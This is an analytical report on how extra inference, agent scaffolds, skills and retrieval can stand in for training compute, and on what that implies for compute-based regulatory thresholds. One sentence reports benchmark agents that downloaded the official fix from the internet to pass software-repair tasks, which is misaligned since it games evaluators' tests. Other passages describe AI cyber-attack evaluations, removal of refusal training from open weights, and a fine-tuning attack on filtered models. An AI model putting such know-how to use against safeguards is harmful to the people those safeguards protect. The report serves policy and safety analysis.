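This analysis mostly compares different models, which may differ in many ways besides the length of their answers, so it can't show exactly what would happen if a user gave one model more time. The curves must also flatten as scores approach 100%. The analysis also includes a better-controlled comparison of two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model scored higher at every setting. It also gained five times as much per additional token as the smaller one on a test of scientific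 programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of tool use in conversations. Each of these rates was calculated from just two settings.

Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla states the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio of those numbers is 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure fits the earlier estimate that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute can make up for one order of magnitude less training compute.

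Token counts don't measure computation directly, however, because models with more training compute are usually larger, and a larger model uses more operations on every token. If both groups had the number of weights that makes the best use of their training compute, the better-trained models would be about three times as large (the square root of ten). The smaller models would then use 14 times as many tokens but only four or five times as much computation. This is only an illustration, since real models depart from those proportions and developers do not publish the size of most leading ones. It suggests that measuring the rate in tokens can make inference look like a less efficient substitute for training than it is.

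For the model with 70 billion weights, generating 1.6 million tokens takes

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The model's training compute would be enough for about 28 million answers of 1.6 million tokens each. But the token counts in the analysis appear to cover a complete run of the test, not a single answer. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens would be about 8,000 per question, and the training compute would be enough to answer about 5.6 billion questions. The factor of two covers only the multiplication by the weights. Very long texts need more computation because the model also has to relate each new token to those before it.

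A person who wants a few good answers can get the equivalent of ten times the training by spending more computation on each one, for a tiny fraction of the cost of training. But a company that wants the same improvement for all its users has to pay for it on every request, and with billions of requests it might do better to train a larger model.

### Hacking tasks

Cybersecurity is a useful test because the tasks are hard, the ability is dangerous, and a hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on experiments conducted with Irregular, a security company. AISI gave each model up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million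 to 50 million tokens. Runs at the highest limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

Older models had gained little from such budgets because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failure. The newer models, released in November 2025, continued to improve. They also used a scaffold that summarised earlier work whenever the input filled up, and AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

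In *More compute, more capability*, AISI later estimated the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the leading models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks also need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour's work uses millions, and a week's work uses billions.

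The largest exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on this exercise and a smaller industrial one, and found no point at which more compute stopped helping. A later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, did find such a point for two of five models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, levelled off after far fewer, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further even with more tokens.

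Gains in other fields depend heavily on the task and on the budget that testers already allow. McFadyen and colleagues compared each benchmark's usual budget with a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
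| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models. The two software benchmarks show little gain because their usual budgets are already large, but AISI found a rise of about 25% on them when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, models gained almost nothing even when the budget went from 16,000 tokens to 10 million. AISI suggests that extra compute helps little where feedback is weak and most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit, so hacking benefits more than most fields.

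### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The price falls 75-fold a year just after a score is first reached, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

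Other estimates vary with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on another. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of running a broad set of tests at a given level of performance fell by a median of 73-fold a year, but weighted averages of the same data ranged from 27-fold to 32,000-fold, depending on whether they included one early reasoning model.

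These figures are prices, not amounts of computation. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score fell six times as fast as the price of compute, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall. Much of the rest probably comes from better models, more efficient software and competition between sellers. Someone who runs the same weights for longer gets only part of this saving. The rest is a separate problem for a fixed threshold, because a new model may match an older leading model with less training and less inference.

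The price of inference also affects how quickly a capability spreads. If a system needs 100 times more inference to reach a given level of capability, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, and Ord expects this to reduce the initial impact of very capable systems. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that he may overstate how long inference stays expensive, since the dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly.

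### Ord's argument about thresholds

Ord argues against relying on training compute because extra inference can make a model below a threshold as capable as one above it. With 10,000 times the normal inference, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Someone who wanted help with a chemical or biological weapon, for example, could use a very large multiple of the normal inference on only the few questions that mattered.

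In February 2025 Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of using thresholds. In his more moderate October version, he describes it as a complication and does not conclude that governments should abandon thresholds. His reason is that highly trained models also benefit from inference and are still likely to be the most capable.

The jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ is larger than most of the evidence supports. It comes from the formula, which equates 10,000 times the inference with 2.8 orders of magnitude of training. But Pistillo and Villalobos expect gains on most tasks to level off at around two orders of magnitude, and only mathematics and coding to reach three or four. As evidence that the plateaus are moving, Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini without levelling off. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison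 doesn't show what one model would gain from a 10,000-fold increase.

DeepSeek-R1 is the most commonly cited example of a model below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that performed like one above it. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* notes that R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1, and presents this as a case of extended inference making up for less training. But o1 also writes long chains of thought, so the comparison can't show that inference made the difference. R1's reinforcement learning, which its base model lacked, may also explain the result. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* attributes DeepSeek's closeness to OpenAI on some benchmarks to a third factor, more efficient use of compute. To isolate the effect of inference, a tester would have to run R1 at several reasoning lengths and compare the results with those of better-trained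 models at a normal length. Whatever the cause, R1 shows that a model trained with well under 10²⁵ FLOP can match a leading system on published tests, which is a problem for the threshold.

AISI's hacking results support Ord on the value of a few compute-heavy attempts. They show performance in a dangerous field improving up to tens of millions of tokens, for about $10 a run. For the model with 70 billion weights, 50 million tokens would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, around a millionth of its training compute. But AISI tested leading models, and the newer ones gained more from large token budgets than the older ones. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a single test score can understate a strong model's abilities than that a modestly trained model can catch up.

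Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain useful, since models with more training score higher at every inference budget. A threshold can therefore still identify the likely leaders, but a model can be dangerous without outperforming them. In the same data, models trained with a tenth of the compute reached the same 70% on GPQA Diamond by using more tokens. On tasks where a user can check the result, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP could plausibly perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and run at an ordinary inference budget. Inference scaling therefore mainly undermines a threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, and matters much less for one meant to give early notice of the strongest models.

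A developer can also use heavy inference during training by letting a model reason at length, training a new version to produce equally good answers directly, and repeating the process. AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. Ord thinks the method could speed up progress considerably, but noted in 2025 that no laboratory had yet made it work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for it were in place, including small models that are cheap to run, but saw no direct evidence that laboratories were doing it. The European total would include most of this computation. However, the threshold applies only once the developer places the model on the EU market, so a company could improve a model a great deal internally before any duty began.

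Ord considers adding deployment-time inference to the legal total, but objects that the rule would then depend on how each person uses a model, whereas the present rule applies to the model itself. His alternative is to set two thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP for any model, and a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. The lower threshold would cover R1, and would also cover the 70-billion-weight model if it had reasoning training. In early 2025, it would have applied to only a small group of models. Leading developers now train for long reasoning as standard, so the two thresholds would work much like a single threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, with many more models to review.

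## Tools and agent scaffolds

AISI could not say how much of the improvement in its hacking tests came from the scaffold. Several research groups have kept a model fixed and changed only the scaffold, which most of their papers call a harness. The model's success rate barely changed in some comparisons and changed by more than 30 percentage points in others. Some scaffold changes hardly affected the success rate but multiplied the cost.

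### How a scaffold can rescue a task

ProgramBench, a software engineering test, gives an agent a working program and asks it to write a new one that behaves the same way. The agent can run the original to see what it does. The scaffold assembles the model's first input from the task, general instructions and a description of each tool. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured the instructions and tool descriptions at 16,600 tokens in Anthropic's Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line.

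The model may then write a plan, which the scaffold can store and show again at later steps. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only small gains from this on ProgramBench.

Next the model requests a tool, for example to run the original program on a certain input, and the scaffold returns the result. Even a capable model can fail at this step if its response reaches the length limit and is cut off. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, does not. In one set of Liu and Han's runs, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended with a cut-off response, and all but one failed. A tool call can also produce an error message, which the model can react to only if the scaffold passes it on.

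A long task eventually produces more text than the model can take in at once. mini-SWE-agent stops at that point, which ended 11 of one model's 45 attempts at hard repair tasks. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the history instead and lost at most one attempt each this way. Most of the 11 were tasks that the model also failed in the other two scaffolds, so better memory would have helped with few of them. Shortening the history lowered ProgramBench scores by four to five points for both models that Hu and colleagues tested, probably because it removed detailed requirements that the agent still needed. On shopping and travel-planning tasks, however, *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) reports that success fell by about seven points without this shortening. An agent with no memory of its progress also tends to repeat itself. In *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), removing the system's memory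 raised the number of tasks with repeated, pointless observations from 14 to 48.

Before the agent finishes, the scaffold can run tests or have another copy of the model review the work. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) separates the effects of planning, which may help an agent complete a task, from those of verification, which may stop it from presenting a wrong result as finished. A check can also block a harmful action before it happens. Without its check, the system in *Trace-to-Architecture* failed disastrously on 16 more tasks, and in 12 of them the failure occurred at the action the check would have blocked. The loop stops when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on steps or time.

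Hu and colleagues built a scaffold called NanoHarness by adding file tools, planning, history compression, helper agents and written guidance to mini-SWE-agent. On one ProgramBench task, an agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times without covering its main functions, and its copy of the program passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, the agent ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. On another task, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original only three times before it started writing, and its copy passed 62%. In NanoHarness, it ran the original 45 times and its copy passed 75%. These two tasks are favourable cases, and across all 200 tasks NanoHarness improved the two models' scores by 7.4 and 6.2 points. File tools and helpers with narrow jobs, such as comparing the two programs' behaviour, contributed most, while general-purpose helpers made the results worse.

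### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues usually based their 2023 estimates of compute-equivalent gain on cases where a small model with an addition beat a larger model without it. Toolformer, for instance, outperformed GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain on those tests was more than 20. Toolformer improved little on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

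| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (several tools) | over 20 on three kinds of question | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT (a web browser) | over 13 on one question-answering test | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language test, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
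| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on one mathematics test | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
| LATS (an agent scaffold) | over 10 on one programming test | none | about 80 times |

Most of the gains in the survey were above 5, and some were above 20. When no suitable pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in training compute. LATS, which explores several courses of action and returns to the promising ones, scored 39 points higher than a simpler agent on a test that requires combining facts. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the same test with about ten times the training compute. The estimated gain is therefore

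10^(39/15) ≈ 400.

This line rests on two data points, and the survey calls the result very uncertain. LATS's gain of more than 10 in programming is better supported, because GPT-3.5 with the scaffold beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. But LATS also used about 80 times as much inference. By Ord's formula, that increase alone is equivalent to using about 21 times the training compute (80⁰·⁷). The result therefore does not show that the scaffold's structure added anything beyond extra computation.

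The survey drew on published results, usually from a single paper for each addition, so its authors could not choose the tests or train matching models. Researchers who propose an addition tend to report the tests on which it does well. Some of the larger models in the comparisons were also trained on too little data for their size, which made them easier to beat. The estimates for chain of thought shrank when Davidson and colleagues used data from newer models.

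The survey gave no estimate for many scaffolds because a model without a scaffold has no score to compare. It suggested comparing different scaffolds on the same tasks, and most of the 2026 studies do this. They measure differences in success or cost between two scaffolds, which do not convert into training compute.

### Experiments with the model held fixed

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on 139 questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The baseline scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting in a single loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before using any tools. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and ran each combination of scaffold and model three times per question.

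On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the baseline and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's scores differed by 4 points across the three scaffolds on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs interrupted by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The fault mainly affected the two more structured scaffolds, so counting the interrupted runs as failures penalizes those scaffolds for the fault, but excluding the runs may overstate their scores if the interrupted runs were on harder questions.

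The baseline also had a web browser instead of the search tool the two structured scaffolds used, and it had no text editor, so its lower scores may partly reflect its tools rather than the structure of its loop. The comparison between the two structured scaffolds does not have this problem. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so it is unclear how large the gaps would be in normal use.

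Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed existing results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on agent benchmarks. On a test of reproducing published research, changing the scaffold could cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They also predicted each score from the benchmark and the price, and found that adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

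That result depends on which scaffolds the leaderboard includes. The usual comparison is between a scaffold built for one benchmark and a general one that takes every action by writing Python code. The general scaffold works badly for some models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on one software test with a specialised scaffold and 34% with the general one. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that all their effects are relative to the general scaffold, and that the specialised scaffolds may fit their own benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere.

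Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences in success. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold tended to fail in its own way with both models. OpenCode, for example, often sat in an idle loop until time ran out.

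Liu and Han ran the same model in the same scaffold more than once, a control that the earlier comparisons lacked. They used seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On 45 hard software repairs, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%. No scaffold was best overall, but the choice of scaffold had real effects for particular models. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others with one Qwen model, and 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks.

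| Study | Comparison | Difference in success | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 3 scaffolds, 5 models, research questions | 3 to 28 points | about 3-fold in tool calls, on average |
| Gundlach and colleagues | leaderboard data, 18 models, 8 benchmarks | large for some models, negative for others | up to about 100-fold at equal accuracy |
| Vats and Golev | 3 scaffolds, 2 models, 50 command-line tasks | 0 to 8 points | up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task |
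| Liu and Han | 3 scaffolds, 7 models, mainly software repair | mostly within 5 points, up to 14 | from 3% to 4-fold |

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Claude Code and OpenCode are finished products, and mini-SWE-agent is a well-tested tool, so swapping one for another measures the difference between good scaffolds. The leaderboard data, by contrast, include a scaffold that works very badly with some models. Scores also depend on how fully the scaffold is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19% with a minimal connection and 73% with a complete one.

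The tasks also differ. Software repair usually means changing a few functions in existing files, and developers have trained models heavily on it. A current model may need only a command line for it. Web research depends more on which tools the scaffold provides, and Starace's scaffolds did not all provide the same ones. Tools can also change what a test measures. When Liu and Han first allowed web access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official repair from the internet. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

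Chance explains some of the remaining spread. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Vats and Golev used 50 tasks and ran each combination once, so their results are compatible with either no difference between scaffolds or a moderately large one.

Cost varies more than success because most scaffolds send the whole history back to the model at every step. If the opening text has P tokens and each step adds h tokens, then n steps require a total input of

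nP + h × n(n − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that takes twice as many steps sends about four times as much history. With one DeepSeek model, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on average and Claude Code took 104. Claude Code's opening text is much longer, but mini-SWE-agent would still use more input if each step added more than about 360 tokens, and in practice it did use more. An agent can therefore waste a great deal of computation reaching the same answer, and how much it wastes depends on how the model behaves in that scaffold.

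Claims that scaffolds matter more than models depend just as much on what is compared. Zhang and colleagues make the claim only for long tasks and models of similar ability. In their main example, six leading models differed by 4.9 points in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 alone gained 9.5 points from a change of scaffold. Liu and Han cite a benchmark with the opposite result, where five scaffolds differed by 4.9 points and twelve models by 16.8. Models will appear to matter less if the ones compared are similar, and the same is true of scaffolds.

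### Written skills

A skill is a folder containing written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples. The scaffold shows the model a list of available skills, and the model opens the ones it needs. Adding a skill doesn't require training the model, and the same files work with different models.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks in eight fields, with and without skills written by people. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4 and 26 percentage points. The gain was 29 points in natural science and 19 in cybersecurity, though the cybersecurity figure comes from only seven tasks. Gains were smaller in software engineering (12 points) and mathematics (10 points), perhaps because models already know more of the procedures in those fields.

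The benchmark's rules forbid skills that contain the answer to a specific task, and automated checks look for leaked file names, numbers and commands. But reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain probably overstates how much skills would help on a randomly chosen task. The set of tasks has also changed over time, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores from different versions.

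When agents had to write their own skills, their success rate fell 8 to 12 points below the level without any skills in the three combinations tested. Agents sometimes failed to find the skills they had written, spent effort on writing them that the task itself needed, or followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded. The benefit of skills seems to come from the human expertise in the documents, so that expertise limits what skills can add. However, an expert has to write a procedure down only once for other people to use it.

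### Automated scaffold search

Models can improve scaffolds, even if they write poor skills for themselves. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a folder with the code, scores and complete logs of earlier scaffolds. The agent read the logs to work out why attempts had failed, then wrote new scaffolds. The system tested them on a set of tasks, added the results to the folder and repeated the process. A typical search tried about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and took a few hours. The weights of the model inside the scaffold never changed. On a text classification task, the median scaffold scored 50% when the agent could read the logs and 35% when it saw only code and scores.

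Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using a scaffold produced by the search. It scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 81.8% in the best scaffold on the public leaderboard, although Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the 81.8% score from the published code. The search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, so the 76.4% score partly reflects tuning to them. Lee and colleagues checked the scaffolds for task-specific text, but this can't detect every form of overfitting.

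Tests on new material show smaller gains. The best scaffold for text classification beat a leading hand-designed method by 7.7 points on the kinds of data used in the search and by 2.9 points on nine new datasets. In mathematics, a scaffold found with one small model improved the scores of five models, four of which the search had not used, by an average of 4.7 points. So some of what the search finds carries over to other models.

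The computation involved is small next to training. In the largest setting, testing one scaffold produced up to 10 million tokens of logs. If somebody tried 60 scaffolds for the 70-billion-weight model and generated that many tokens for each, the search would take

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁸) ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or about one 75,000th of the model's training compute. This leaves out the coding agent's own work and the cost of rereading long histories, but even a hundred times as much would be a small fraction. When a customer runs the search, none of it counts toward the model's training total. *WHALE* (2026) combines the same kind of search with further training of the weights, which would count as training, though a search for a better scaffold does not need it.

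### Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

If scaffolds only made up for weaknesses in today's models, they would matter less as models improved, and some results fit this pattern. On a software repair benchmark, Hu and colleagues found that OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold than mini-SWE-agent, beat it by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 5.5 with its successor. Epoch AI also reports that scaffolds matter more for weaker models. Changing the scaffold moved scores on the same benchmark by up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 11% for GPT-5. In *Gamma* (2026), which tests memory in object-handling tasks, the scaffold added 25 points for a model with 0.8 billion weights and 15 points for one with 9 billion.

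A strong model also has less room to improve on an easy test. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of the ordinary repair tasks in each of Liu and Han's three scaffolds, so no scaffold could have raised its score much.

On harder and more open-ended work, stronger models can benefit more from a scaffold than weaker ones. On ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues found that only the newest Qwen and DeepSeek models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold held for the three Claude models on the easier questions when runs affected by the software fault were left out, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from weakest to strongest. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model gained the most. Using a scaffold can itself require ability. *Harness-Zero* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of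 a model reviews every action that another copy proposes. Two stronger models scored 1 and 4 points higher with this method than with a scaffold found by automated search, but the weakest model scored 12 points lower.

A scaffold plausibly helps most with tasks just beyond what a model can do without it, because a much weaker model can't use the scaffold well and a much stronger one doesn't need it. As models improve, elaborate scaffolds would stop helping with easy tasks and start helping with harder ones. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern among the DeepSeek models, where OpenCode helped mid-range models more than the weakest or strongest. But few studies cover a wide range of models on equally hard tasks, and none of these results shows how much room for improvement remains.

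### Copying a scaffold

A scaffold is ordinary software, and skills are mostly text. mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and OpenHands are free to download, and Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public collections. People can copy these files without a large cluster of chips and run them without a licence from the model's developer. Once somebody has published a useful scaffold, a regulator has no practical way to recall it.

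Keeping a scaffold secret gives limited protection. Gundlach and colleagues, who argue that companies should protect scaffolds as well as weights, note that the software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. A competitor may not need a leak to build a comparable scaffold. NanoHarness, which uses a handful of standard components, came within about two points of Claude Code on ProgramBench with both models. Automated search makes such imitation even easier.

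A scaffold's benefit is harder to copy than its files. Liu and Han cite a finding that models trained on the records of one scaffold can lose as much as 29 points when moved to another. A company that trains its model and scaffold together may have an advantage that neither provides alone. Gundlach and colleagues think that this could concentrate the industry further and that a leaked scaffold is less dangerous if it works well only with a model that remains secret. A developer can also make a scaffold depend on an online service that the developer controls. These protections do little when the model is open-weight, since anyone can try it with many scaffolds and keep the best, or train it to suit one.

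Skills can be copied freely, and they can improve weaker models. In the same scaffold, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, solved 26.9% of the SkillsBench tasks without skills and 50.1% with them, while GPT-5.5 went from 51.5% to 67.3%. GPT-5.5 kept its lead, but skills brought DeepSeek V4 Pro almost to GPT-5.5's score without them, with no additional training compute.

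## Retrieval and supplied documents

People write skills for models to follow, whereas retrieval draws on documents that people wrote for other readers, such as textbooks, research papers and company files. Many leading developers leave dangerous material out of the training data as a safety measure. Retrieval complicates this, because a user who can supply the missing document may not need the model to have learned it.

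### How retrieval works

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a store of 380 billion words from web pages, books, academic papers and forums. Before anyone asks a question, their software indexes the store. It cuts the documents into passages of 256 words, about 1.9 billion in all, and a separate model called an encoder turns each passage into a list of 768 numbers. Passages about similar things get similar lists. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a list as well, and the software scores each passage by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

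score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₇₆₈p₇₆₈,

where q is the question's list and p the passage's.

The full lists take up more than five terabytes, too much to hold in memory on an ordinary server. The software therefore searches a compressed copy, which gives a rough set of candidates in under a second. A stronger encoder ranks these at full precision, and some systems also have a language model read each one and rate how helpful it is. The software then places the best few passages before the question, with the closest match last, and the model answers from the combined text.

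Searching takes very little computation. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that searching 22 million documents takes about 7 million operations, while even a model with 0.6 billion weights needs about 1.7 trillion to read the results and answer.

Knowledge in a model's weights is available for every question without a search, and the model can combine it freely. But it is expensive to update, and nobody can easily trace a fact to its source or delete it. The operator of a document store can add or delete a file in minutes. However, the model receives only the few passages the search returns, so the store doesn't help if those passages are a poor match for the question.

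An agent with web search writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search further. The extra searches don't always improve its answers. On difficult science and mathematics questions, a single search of Lyu and colleagues' own store matched or beat a published agent system that searched the web repeatedly.

### More documents or more training

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of retrieval in units of training compute in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. They trained five models with between 5.6 × 10²¹ and 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP, then let each one search the text collections used for its training. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, retrieval helped as much as multiplying training compute by 4.9, on average. The multiplier was 7.2 for the second-smallest model and 2.9 for the largest, whose score rose from 76% to 82%.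 Removing passages that overlapped with the exam questions made little difference. The models had already trained on much of this text, so pre-training evidently leaves a good deal of it unlearned.

The 70-billion-weight model was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would need a gain of only 1.6 to perform on this exam like a model at the EU threshold. Retrieval might well provide that, but the model's training compute is almost nine times that of the largest model Fang and colleagues tested, and the gain fell as models grew.

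Ning and colleagues varied the size of the document store instead, using models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. On two of three sets of factual questions, a model with 4 billion weights beat one with 8 billion when it had twice as many documents. This comparison slightly favors the smaller model, because the larger one also improves with the extra documents. Very small models needed six to ten times as many documents to match the next size up. Most of the benefit came from the first 22 million documents, which let the models answer 16% to 21% of the questions they had previously got wrong. The next 22 million added only 3 to 4 percentage points.

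In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same early flattening with models of up to 3 billion weights. A store with one token of text per weight typically gave 91% of the largest improvement they observed. These results suggest that somebody who wants help with one subject needs only a modest collection of the right documents, which is much easier to assemble than a copy of the web.

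None of this gives a fixed rate at which stored text replaces training text. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) points out that the value of a store depends on its index, its contents and how well the model uses what it retrieves, and that a fair comparison should include the cost of building and running the store.

### Tasks that retrieval helps little

Fang and colleagues also gave a store to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and tested it on several kinds of question.

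| Test | Without retrieval (%) | With retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 1.5 | 74.0 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 71.6 | 77.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| GPQA, physics | 28.3 | 36.0 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 26.4 | 28.6 |
| GPQA, biology | 46.2 | 46.7 |

When a question asks for an obscure fact, retrieving the right passage almost answers it. GPQA consists of graduate-level questions that non-experts struggle with even when they can search the web, and retrieval added about two points or less on its chemistry and biology questions. Singh and colleagues likewise found that better searching helped on questions that depend on knowledge but hardly changed results on others, where the model's reasoning ability seems to be the limit.

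Retrieval can also improve results on reasoning tasks. Earlier researchers had reported that it made no difference or made results worse, which Lyu and colleagues attribute partly to stores that were too narrow. With their broader store, the same Llama model rose from 40% to 53% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of the exam that puts more weight on reasoning, and from 47% to 56% on competition mathematics. A store of mathematical text alone raised the mathematics score by about six points, while a store of general educational text lowered it by one. A retrieved page can contain a method or a similar worked problem as well as a fact, but it helps only if the model can apply it. Fang and colleagues suspect that where retrieval failed, the model had mostly ignored the passage.

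### Filtering the training data

A developer who doesn't want a model to help with biological weapons, for example, can train it to refuse, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove that training. The developer can also try unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it no longer shows some piece of knowledge. Filtering removes the relevant text from the training data before training starts.

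In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) carried out the best-known test of filtering. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For the filtered models, a program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of specialised vocabulary. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pre-training collection. The other version passed some flagged documents to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models scored far lower than the unfiltered model on questions about related but fairly harmless biology, which were used to measure knowledge of the sensitive topics, and did as well on general tests.

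O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. The attack used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could go on for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computation, since the research dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make.

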